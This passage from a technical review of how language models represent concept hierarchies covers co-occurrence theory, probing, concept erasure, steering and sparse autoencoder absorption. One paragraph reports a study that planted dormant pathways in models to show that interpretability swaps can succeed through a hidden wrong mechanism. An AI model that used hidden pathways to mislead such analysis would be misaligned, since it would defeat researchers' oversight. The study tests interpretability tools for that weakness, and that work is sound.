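The network also makes temporary mistakes. Before it distinguishes the two animals, it gives "can fly" a value of 0.5 for both, and the salmon's value drops to 0 later. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, for example that worms have bones. In a network with a single matrix, every mode reaches half its final strength at the same moment, so it never goes through a stage of representing only the broad distinctions.

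### What the theory does not guarantee

In a four-item table like this one, the animal–plant mode is stronger than the finer ones only if siblings share more properties than non-siblings do. Real categories may be less regular. In the theory, the broadest categories always have the largest singular values when the data follow an ordinary branching tree, but Rosch and colleagues found that people favour a middle level such as "bird". Saxe and colleagues show that a middle level can have the largest singular values if its categories contrast sharply with one another.

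The tree comes from the data, and the same learning process, which has no bias towards trees, produces other shapes from other data. If items form a ring, with neighbours sharing the most properties, the modes are waves around the ring, and the hidden activations reflect that ring. Properties such as "male" and "female" produce modes that group items from different branches of the taxonomy.

The geometry also depends on the size of the starting weights. Networks that start from small weights end up with nearly the same similarities between items as one another, even though their individual neurons differ. Networks that start from large random weights learn to give the same answers, but the similarities vary from one network to another. A network can therefore give correct answers without hierarchical geometry, even when the data are perfectly hierarchical.

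### From properties to text

Language models learn from text instead of a table of properties. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) replaces that table with one that records which words can follow which contexts. "Dog" and "cat" can follow many of the same contexts, much as two animals share properties. Under simplifying assumptions, the modes of this table determine the word vectors, and the model learns the strongest modes first.

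They also trained a two-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". It distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, but learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, only between the 40th and 200th passes.

The proof is further from real models than this experiment because it uses squared error instead of the usual training loss and assumes at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions. In samples from children's stories and Wikipedia, the clearest groups were mostly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute this to small samples and short contexts, but the result shows that the broadest distinctions in text don't have to be taxonomic.

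### Trees from word co-occurrence

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart derive a tree from how often words appear near each other. They measure this with

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear together within a window of 16 words, with closer pairs counting more. PᵢPⱼ is the probability expected if the words were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated words and cannot exceed 2. Mikolov and colleagues' embedding method, word2vec, produces vectors whose dot products approximate M, so any tree structure in the co-occurrence statistics should also appear in the vectors.

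Nava and Wyart found that, on average, M falls steadily in English Wikipedia as the number of WordNet steps between two words increases. Their fitted curve is

M ≈ 1.967 exp(−1.235 × number of steps)

Each extra step reduces the average by about 71%, from 0.57 at one step to 0.17 at two and 0.01 at four.

They then assumed that M depends only on the number of steps and that every concept above the lowest level has exactly two children. Swapping "bird" and "fish", along with everything below them, leaves all distances in the tree unchanged, so any word outside those two branches is equally related to both. They proved that each component of the vectors can therefore either treat the branches alike or contrast them, and that contrasts between large branches are at least as strong as contrasts between small ones because M falls with distance.

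For a tree of seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish), the fitted curve gives leading eigenvalues of about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8. The first component has the same sign for every word, the second separates plants from animals, and the other two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The components come in the same order as in the four-item example, but here the order reflects their strength in the finished vectors, not when a network learns them.

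The tree structure is also weak. If the vectors matched the fitted curve exactly, most of each word's vector would be specific to that word. A parent and child would have a cosine of 0.29, compared with 0.82 for "bird" and "owl" in the simplified hierarchical example, and two siblings would have a cosine of 0.08.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, each with three levels below the root. For each tree, they compared the k strongest components of the real vectors with the k strongest that the fitted curve predicts:

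g(k) = (1/k) ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²

The columns of Uₖ are the real components, and those of Vₖ are the predicted ones. The score is 1 if both sets span the same space and averages k/15 for random directions. It must compare spaces rather than single components because the bird–fish and flower–tree contrasts are equally strong in theory, so a little noise can mix them.

The researchers sampled up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 root words. Both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the predictions substantially better than the same vectors shuffled among all the words. That baseline is easy to beat because shuffling replaces 15 related words with 15 unrelated ones, and any group of related words might score higher. A stricter baseline shuffles the vectors only within each tree, so that "animal" might swap places with "daisy". The real arrangements beat this baseline too. Smaller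 trees of seven words allowed the researchers to test 144 roots, and most of those also beat it.

The result covers a favourable part of the vocabulary, because the researchers left out ambiguous and multi-token words and used a tree only if they could find two suitable children at every branching point. They also tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, using each word alone as the prompt. The match was still better than the baselines but much weaker than for unembedding vectors, so co-occurrence explains the geometry of those vectors better than that of internal activations. Hu and colleagues likewise report that co-occurrence statistics do not fully explain the similarities between concepts that different language models share, although they studied concepts in context and did not test for trees.

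Nava and Wyart also reproduced Park and colleagues' right angles in artificial co-occurrence embeddings built from the fitted curve alone. They used independent 70% samples of each concept's words, the version of the test that shuffled vectors fail. Passing this version is therefore evidence of hierarchical structure, but hierarchical co-occurrence statistics are enough to pass it.

### A taxonomy of invented words

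Real words make it hard to separate the possible causes of hierarchical geometry, because birds share properties and their names appear in similar sentences and often together. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing a taxonomy of eight entities with made-up properties, described in sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely". Siblings shared six properties, entities one level further apart shared four, and the rest shared two. These overlaps give leading eigenvalues of 28, 12, 4 and 4, in the same proportions as the 7, 3, 1 and 1 of the earlier example.

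The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models for 5,000 steps. No sentence named a category. They then grouped the entities by the similarity of their activations in a middle-to-late layer, which recovered the correct tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly in a small Pythia model. Their grouping method always returns a balanced tree, so the shape is not evidence. But eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, and the method did not find the correct arrangement before the models were trained on the sentences.

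The models also generalised between siblings in the tree. The training text described an extra property for one entity but not for its sibling. For the sibling, the models gave this property a higher probability than properties of entities from other categories. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, this difference disappeared, so the invented names alone could not have produced it.

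With the same amount of data, larger models showed a smaller advantage. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models can memorise each fact separately, which reduces the pressure to represent shared categories. If so, the same facts may produce a more hierarchical representation in a small model and a flatter one in a large model. Training for longer on ordinary text before introducing the taxonomy increased the advantage. The advantage faded within a few hundred steps after the invented sentences stopped, so a tree found at one point in training may not last.

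### The order of learning in real models

Evidence from snapshots of language models during training is less clear about whether broad concepts come first. He et al. found that probes for broad WordNet categories beat their controls within the first 1% of Pythia's training, and that 33 of the 35 categories improved most in that period. This fits the theory, but they did not test narrower categories, which might have become readable just as early.

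In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), features from early snapshots of Pythia and OLMo mostly detected details such as suffixes and irregular plurals, while later ones detected more abstract patterns, such as named entities. This seems to be the reverse of learning broad categories before narrow ones, but a suffix is not a kind of named entity, so the features changed in type rather than moving up or down a taxonomy.

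The geometry can also weaken later in training. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that the similarities between a small model's activations on artificial languages reflected categories of meaning at first, but less so later. Testing only the finished model could therefore miss structure that was clear earlier.

A direct test would train probes for "animal", "bird" and "owl" at every snapshot, using the same number of words for each concept. It should use both activations and unembedding vectors, because activations can contain information before the unembedding vectors reflect it.

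### Whether the geometry needs a purpose

Park and colleagues derived right angles between vectors from what steering requires, whereas Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". These claims partly address different questions, because the steering argument does not explain how training would produce vectors at right angles.

The two accounts do differ on small deviations from 90 degrees. If the steering argument is right, these deviations are noise, whereas if co-occurrence is responsible, the angles should be slightly off even without noise, by amounts that depend on the text. Researchers could calculate the expected deviation for each parent and child from a corpus and compare it with the deviation in a language model. A close match across hundreds of pairs would favour co-occurrence, while deviations that vanish as the estimates improve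 would favour the steering account.

A more decisive experiment would edit the training corpus so that birds appear near mammals no more often than near tools, but leave the facts about each animal unchanged. If the right angles still appeared, direct co-occurrence could not be their cause. The experiment with the invented taxonomy comes close to this design. Its passages listed all eight entities in random order, so siblings were no closer together in the text than other pairs, and the models still learned the tree. Shared properties were enough, as Saxe and colleagues would predict. But shared properties also make a common "animal" component useful for predicting text, so this result does not fully separate the effect of the text's statistics from the effect of the component's usefulness.

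A hierarchy is defined by the relation between child and parent vectors, so it is just as real when it comes from the statistics of the text. But this origin limits what a positive test can show about the language model. If word2vec vectors trained on the same text pass equally well, the test is no evidence that the model has learned more about the taxonomy than which words occur together. Word2vec is therefore a useful baseline alongside shuffled labels.

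Geometry that comes from statistics can also help a network generalize. When the network that Saxe and colleagues studied learns a new property of one item, it extends the property to other items in proportion to the similarity of their hidden activations. In the four-item example, a new fact about the canary would carry over to the salmon with a strength of 0.37 and to the oak with 0.14. To find out whether a language model relies on its geometry in this way, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its output changes as predicted.

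## Testing whether the model uses the hierarchy

A network can hold information that has no effect on its answer. In *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave recordings to Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts sound, and told it to reply "ready" whatever the recording contained. They could still read "dog" from its late activations. For a random pair of recordings, one of barking and one of something else, the barking had the higher "dog" score 87% of the time.

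This can happen because a probe picks up any direction that separates its examples, but the rest of the network may respond to only a few directions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly the output of four language models reacts to small changes to an activation. The effective number of directions that mattered was 23 to 47, about 1% of the total, and these directions changed with the text. Researchers therefore change activations directly, which they call an intervention, to test whether a model uses a concept.

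### What a used hierarchy predicts

In the hierarchical version of the earlier example, an owl is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first coordinate stands for "animal", and the others stand for the refinements for birds, fish and owls, in that order. Adding "fish", (1, 0, 1, 0), and subtracting "bird", (1, 1, 0, 0), gives (1, 0, 1, 1). If the model uses these vectors, it should now treat the owl as a fish but still as an animal. Setting the first coordinate of the original owl vector to zero erases "animal" and leaves (0, 1, 0, 1). This lowers the dot product with "bird" from 2 to 1, so the model should also get worse at answering questions about birds.

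| Intervention | If the model uses a hierarchy | If the concepts are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Change "bird" to "fish" | "animal" stays intact | "animal" stays intact |
| Erase "animal" | "animal" and "bird" both weaken | only "animal" weakens |
| Add "bird" to an input about a hammer | "bird" and "animal" both strengthen | only "bird" strengthens |

Changing "bird" to "fish" cannot distinguish a hierarchical representation from a flat one, because "animal" stays intact in both. "Animal" also stays intact if the intervention is too weak to have any effect. Erasing the parent concept, "animal", is a more informative test, but it can miss a hierarchy if later layers recognise birds only by what distinguishes them from other animals. In that case, erasing "animal" will not disturb "bird".

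Wang and colleagues added and removed a "dog" vector in the same audio model. When the model had to choose between dog, cat and other, adding the vector changed 20 of 180 "other" answers to "dog". A "vehicle" vector of the same length changed none, and a random vector changed one. But when the model had to say whether a sound came from an animal, adding or removing the "dog" vector had no more of the expected effect than the controls did. This fits separate "dog" and "animal" concepts better than a hierarchy, because adding a "dog" vector that contained "animal" should have made "animal" more likely. However, the vector came from the model's unembedding vector for the word "dog", so it may capture what makes that word more likely and omit what dogs share with other animals.

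### Erasing a concept

The simplest way to erase a concept is to remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's vector w:

h̃ = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

After one probe's direction is removed, a new probe can often still find the concept along another. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues therefore repeatedly removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained, until probes failed. They then checked whether the model had become worse at predicting words.

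Each removal also takes away whatever else lies along that direction. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for parts of speech. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.1%.

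| Erasure method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

Random removal damaged BERT's accuracy even more than repeated probing did, so the damage from repeated probing is weak evidence that BERT depends heavily on parts of speech. Mean projection removes only the differences between class averages. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes everything a linear probe could detect about the concept. With either method, the loss of accuracy is specific to parts of speech. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model, accuracy rose to about 97% after these two methods but only to 92% after repeated probing.

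Erasing a concept at one layer may not be enough if information about it remains at others. *LEACE* (2023) describes erasing a concept at every layer, working from the first to the last because each erasure changes the activations in later layers.

Researchers could apply this to a taxonomy by erasing "animal" and comparing the damage to answers about birds with the damage to answers about tools. A null result would be hard to interpret. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained a probe to recognise relations between WordNet words, then switched off the features it relied on most. This easily removed the probe's evidence that the second word was more specific, as in "dog" and "beagle", but its evidence that the second word was more general, as in "dog" and "animal", was hard to suppress. They conclude that models encode the relation from a concept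 to its parent redundantly. They measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's output, but if they are right, a model might use "animal" and still show little damage after researchers erase one copy of it. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar resistance in image generators, which still drew bicycles after developers had erased "vehicle".

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that erasure can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

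### Swapping activations between inputs

Swapping tests a more specific claim about how the model reaches its answer. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four models questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models could not recall the answer and had to work out whether a robin is a kind of bird.

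The researchers then used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation so that some of the new coordinates carry a chosen piece of information, in this case whether B is a kind of A. They copied those coordinates from one prompt into another. If the model uses this information, copying the coordinates from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

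In Gemma 2 9B, up to 85% of swaps produced the predicted answer, which equals the model's own accuracy on such questions. The rate fell to 67% on pairs where similarity was misleading, such as birds and bees, which people judge to be similar although a bee is not a bird. In the other three models, the rate fell from 80–83% to 63–65%. When similarity was measured from text instead of people's judgements, the rates fell by only 3 to 5 points.

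Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in these models. The models' answers also leaned towards similarity without the swap, so the swap may have targeted the right information, which may itself mix taxonomy and similarity. Either way, the models do not appear to look up an "is a kind of" link that is independent of similarity, which is how Collins and Quillian's theory says human memory works.

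### Linear Hierarchical Encoding

Sakata and colleagues tested reading and steering together, on their trees of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They used two Llama models and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, starts from the model's own computation. In a prompt that links Tokyo to Japan, a small change to the activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer changes the activation for "Japan" at a later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each coordinate of the second changes with each coordinate of the first. Sakata and colleagues averaged the Jacobians from eight child–parent pairs to get a linear map:

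o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the child's activation and o is the parent's. A separate map was made for each domain and each step in the tree.

To get a vector for "part of Japan", they ran the map backwards and averaged the results over examples whose parent is Japan:

v(Japan) = average of W⁺(o − b), scaled to length one

W⁺ is a low-rank inverse that uses only the strongest components of W. An exact inverse would magnify noise, because it would stretch a thousandfold any direction that W shrinks to a thousandth of its length. For Llama 3.1 8B, W⁺ uses 160 of the 4,096 components.

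The vector with the largest dot product with a child's activation gives the predicted parent. To steer, they added the new parent's vector and subtracted the old one's at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v(new) − v(old))

The intervention succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. They tested the maps on the held-out subtrees described earlier, although they still needed labelled examples to get vectors for the parents in those subtrees.

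| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | Reading accuracy | Intervention success |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation of the parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between classes. Linear Hierarchical Encoding identified parent concepts more accurately than both alternatives in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and was the most effective at steering the model in 18.

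When the researchers shuffled the parents among the test items, accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to about 0.01 in every model, so the method was matching children with their own parents, not just telling specific concepts from general ones. Random directions of the same length changed the parent in only 0.14% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B. That baseline is easy to beat because the model starts with the right answer and a random direction has little effect on any concept. A harder control would subtract the old parent and add an unrelated one, since weakening "Japan" may be enough to put "France" ahead. In a related test on the same model, the new parent became the top answer in only 31% of cases, up from 1%.

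The useful information occupied a small part of the space, since reading and steering both worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions. Reading carried over between domains better than steering did. With one map per domain, the accuracy of reading parents was 0.72 and steering success was 0.51. With a single map for all five domains, these fell to 0.66 and 0.36. When Sakata and colleagues applied a map from one domain to another, reading often still worked, but steering sometimes failed almost completely. There seems to be no general "parent" direction that works across domains, such as for both owls and cities.

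They also argue that the domains share an internal shape. They compared how the points in each set of vectors join into clusters and loops as the allowed distance between neighbours increases. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline, such as nouns from film reviews. Some of this contrast may come from the processing, because the hierarchical vectors had been through the inverse map and averaging, while the nouns' activations came straight from the model.

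### Relations that can be read but not steered

Organisms show the widest gap between reading and steering. These scores cover examples that all four models had answered correctly.

| Model | Reading accuracy, organisms | Intervention success, organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Other results from Sakata and colleagues cast doubt on their view that Qwen3 14B encodes information it barely uses. When they moved organisms to a different parent under the same grandparent, in a prompt with more examples, the new parent overtook the old one 82% of the time on this model. When they used sentences to complete instead of a multiple-choice question, even the simple averaging method's score on Qwen3 14B's organisms rose from 0.15 to 0.54. The score of 0.12 therefore applies only to the particular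 kind of edit and prompt that produced it.

A failure to steer can also come from a poor choice of vector. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the discriminant vector is better for reading than the difference of means, but adding it to an activation from one group doesn't move that activation to the other group's average. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried a range of vectors between these two types for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best vectors for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best vectors for reading were. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that affect the output, which improved steering by 17–118% and reduced detection performance by only 3%.

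### Editing one parent and checking the ancestors

A stricter test changes only a place's direct parent and then checks the model's answers about higher levels. If Tokyo moves from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and Asia. If Tokyo moves to France, the model should place it in Western Europe and Europe. The table gives the share of places for which Llama 3.1 8B behaved as predicted.

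| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 0.42 (changes) | 0.85 (stays) | 0.85 (stays) |
| In another region of the same continent | 0.32 (changes) | 0.55 (changes) | 0.85 (stays) |
| On another continent | 0.30 (changes) | 0.56 (changes) | 0.63 (changes) |

Success on the "stays" cases is weak evidence by itself, because an edit that does nothing also scores well. The averaging method had the best scores for keeping ancestors and the worst for changing them. Across all five domains on this model, 65% of the required changes did not happen, and in 86% of those failures the model's top answer stayed the same.

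The clearest result in favour of a hierarchy comes from organisms. On Llama 3.1 8B, moving an organism to another parent under the same grandparent changed the parent in 85% of cases and kept the grandparent in 96%, so both happened in at least 81%. This matches the prediction that changing "bird" to "fish" leaves "animal" intact, although the same result could occur if the model represented the concepts separately.

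Moves between branches are harder to explain by saying that the model uses a hierarchy. In the last row of the table, the continent changed twice as often as the country, although the researchers had edited only the country. The most extreme case was Qwen3 14B. When the new parent belonged under a different grandparent, the model's answer about the grandparent changed for 80% of organisms, but its answer about the parent changed for only 2%. For at least 78% of organisms, its answers no longer fitted a single tree, as if it had classified a dolphin as both a bird and a cetacean.

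So the model does not seem to infer the continent from the edited country. More likely, the vector for "part of France" already contains "Europe", as the "parent plus refinement" arrangement implies. It could also contain "Europe" because French towns resemble other European towns. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that an edit rewrites the whole tree for each item.

### How interventions can mislead

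An intervention can create an activation that the model would never produce on its own. Suppose the activations for birds fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) found that several common methods produce such activations. These are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and still produce the expected answer.

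To find out how often this could happen, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, modified four language models by planting pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then tested distributed alignment search, a version of which Rodriguez and colleagues used, on a task about "he" and "she". When the planted pathways worked through visibly abnormal neuron activity, 81–100% of the search's successful swaps went mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, almost no successes relied on such activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes of one restricted version of the search were suspect.

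Liu and Chen found that a common check, whether edited activations stay close to natural ones, does not reliably expose the wrong mechanism. On the "he" and "she" task, misleading swaps tended to be closer to natural activations than sound swaps were. Comparing the edit with one at a control position is more informative. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) edited two neighbouring tokens and disturbed their activations about equally. Editing one restored 24% of the model's expressed confidence in its answer, while editing the other restored none, so general disruption cannot explain the effect.

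Editing every layer makes it harder to tell where the model uses a concept. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues estimated their vectors at layer 12. Success was 0.56 when they added the vectors at every layer, 0.40 when they added them only at layers 1 to 10, and 0.04 when they added them only at layers 12 to 21. The model may already have passed the relevant information to other tokens by layer 12. The vectors can change the answer, but the experiment does not show that the model normally retrieves the parent concept from where the researchers found it.

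Large edits also damage unrelated answers. The edits that changed parents in 56% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B also spoiled 21% of correct answers about other concepts. The support vector machine's edits spoiled 19% and succeeded less often, so side effects alone do not explain the advantage of Linear Hierarchical Encoding. To control for side effects, Sadeghi and Becker adjust each vector's strength so that all the vectors change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. A test that erases "animal" needs a similar adjustment. Erasing "animal" should damage "bird" more than an equally disruptive edit that erases an unrelated concept, such as "tool".

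## Finding concepts without labels: sparse autoencoders and their trouble with hierarchy

Probes, angle tests and interventions all require a researcher to choose a concept first, such as "animal", so they cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of vectors from the activations alone, and researchers then work out what each entry stands for. If the dictionary had entries for "animal", "bird" and "owl", researchers could study how they are related without supplying the taxonomy themselves. However, the training objective favours dictionaries in which general entries fail to activate on some examples of their concept or disappear entirely, so a dictionary can look flat even when the network's concepts form a hierarchy.

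### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a list z of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, and a latent "fires" when its strength is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

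ĥ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ + b_dec

Here wᵢ is the vector for latent i. This is the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis, with learned vectors in place of concept vectors. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents and pushes most of them to zero. Each vector wᵢ must have length one, because otherwise training could make the L1 penalty tiny by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the strengths.

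Because there are more latents than dimensions, many combinations of latents could rebuild the same activation, and the sparsity penalty selects among them. The method relies on an assumption about superposition, that if only a few concepts are present in any one input, the sparsest description should be the one the network uses.

Some SAEs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents for each input, and a JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on an input.

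To name a latent, researchers usually collect the texts on which it fires most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what the texts have in common. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, warn that this can be misleading, because the strongest examples give some idea of a latent's precision (the share of its firings that fit the description) but not its recall (the share of fitting inputs on which it fires). An "animal" latent that never fires on dogs would still seem correctly named, because its strongest examples would include cats, owls and trout.

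The standard SAE is a flat model because nothing in its loss relates one latent to another. Reordering the latents leaves the loss unchanged, and no term encourages the "animal" latent to fire whenever the "owl" latent does. A flat dictionary can still express a hierarchy if "animal", "bird" and "owl" all fire on an owl, but each active latent adds to the sparsity penalty. Matryoshka SAEs and other hierarchical designs change the objective to reduce this problem.

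### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives the example of base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64 and base64 that encodes plain text.

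Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to find. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and tokens starting with an uppercase "L". A probe trained on both latents recognised the letter much better than a probe trained on only one. To detect splits, they train a probe on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the concept.

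Splitting is more troublesome when the general latent survives but loses some of its members. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) from a Gemini model. The table shows how the latent for inputs beginning with "a" changes between a dictionary of 512 latents and one of 2,048, with the share of inputs on which each latent fires.

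| Input begins with | "a" latent, 512 latents (%) | "a" latent, 2,048 latents (%) | New specific latent, 2,048 latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96 | 24 | 87 |
| ap | 88 | 34 | 89 |
| as | 99 | 39 | 78 |
| ah | 100 | 100 | none listed |

The "a" latent in the larger dictionary does not fire on most inputs that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as". The new latents fire on these inputs instead, and each of their vectors contains part of the "a" direction. Chanin and colleagues named this failure "feature absorption".

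### Why training favours absorption

Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular unit vectors p and d. Its activation is p + d for a dog and p for any other animal. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both activations perfectly in two ways. The table shows the strengths of the two latents and their total, which determines the L1 penalty.

| Input | Activation | Separate latents, with vectors p and d | Absorption, with vectors p and (p + d)/√2 |
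|---|---|---|---|
| Another animal | p | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Dog | p + d | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty on dogs and leaves it unchanged on other animals. If dogs make up 30% of the animal inputs, the average penalty falls from 1.3 to about 1.12, but the "animal" latent fails to activate on that 30%. A rule that counts active latents also favours absorption, because representing a dog then takes one latent instead of two.

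This saving is possible because every dog is an animal. It isn't possible with "red" and "dog", because each can occur without the other. If the dictionary replaced its "dog" latent with one for "red dog", it could no longer rebuild the activation for a brown dog, since it would have to subtract "red" and latent strengths cannot be negative.

Absorption also changes how the hierarchy appears. With separate latents, the vectors are perpendicular and the hierarchy appears only in the firing, so a researcher who checked only angles would call the dictionary flat. With absorption, the two latents never fire together, so the dictionary would seem flat to someone who checked only firing, but their vectors have a cosine of 0.71, as in the "parent plus refinement" arrangement. Both dictionaries rebuild the same activations perfectly, so the difference between them comes from the penalty, not the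 network.

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in an SAE trained on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of activations, occurred only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the activations that contained its feature. The rarer feature's latent now had a vector that mixed both features.

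### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using spelling, where the right answer is easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and trained a logistic probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at that word. They then examined Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs from Google DeepMind with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and picked the latent that best matched each probe.

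No SAE matched the probes' accuracy. Very sparse SAEs tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and less sparse ones had the reverse. Precision and recall were best balanced at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect tokens that start with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the "starts with S" probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent that fires on variants of "short" did. The cosine between that latent's vector and the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "s" direction as the first latent normally would.

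An intervention confirmed that the model used this contribution. Silencing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than silencing any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from that latent's vector, silencing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

They measured how common such cases are with

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe correctly assigns to the letter

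A token counts as absorbed if it meets three conditions. First, the probe detects its first letter but all the latents for that letter are inactive. Second, one other latent affects the model's answer more than any other latent does, by at least 1.0, measured on the correct letter's score minus the average score of the other letters. Third, that latent's vector has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. This third condition is weak because about one random vector in nine would meet it in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, so the evidence comes mainly from the interventions.

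The absorption rate rose as dictionaries became wider and sparser. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so it is not unique to Gemma Scope. They think their metric underestimates the problem, because it does not count cases where several latents share the absorbed content or the main latent fires weakly. The metric also cannot be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

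The experiment tests a hierarchy in which one feature fires whenever another does, rather than a hierarchy of kinds. The token "short" always starts with "s", just as a dog is always an animal, and the penalty depends only on this kind of regularity. But the spelling results do not show how much absorption affects "animal" and "bird" in practice. To measure that, researchers could train a probe for "animal" on the same activations, then check the "animal" latent's recall separately for dogs, birds, fish and other animals, because average recall could be high even if the latent missed one class entirely.

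### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary that is too narrow has a different problem, known as feature hedging. Absorption puts the parent's direction into the child's latent, whereas hedging puts the child's direction into the parent's latent. Suppose the SAE in the example has room for only one animal latent. If its vector is exactly p, the SAE fails to rebuild d for every dog, and the average squared error over all animals is 0.3. Tilting the vector to about 0.94p + 0.35d adds a small error for other animals but reduces the average to 0.19. (This calculation leaves out the L1 penalty and the bias.)

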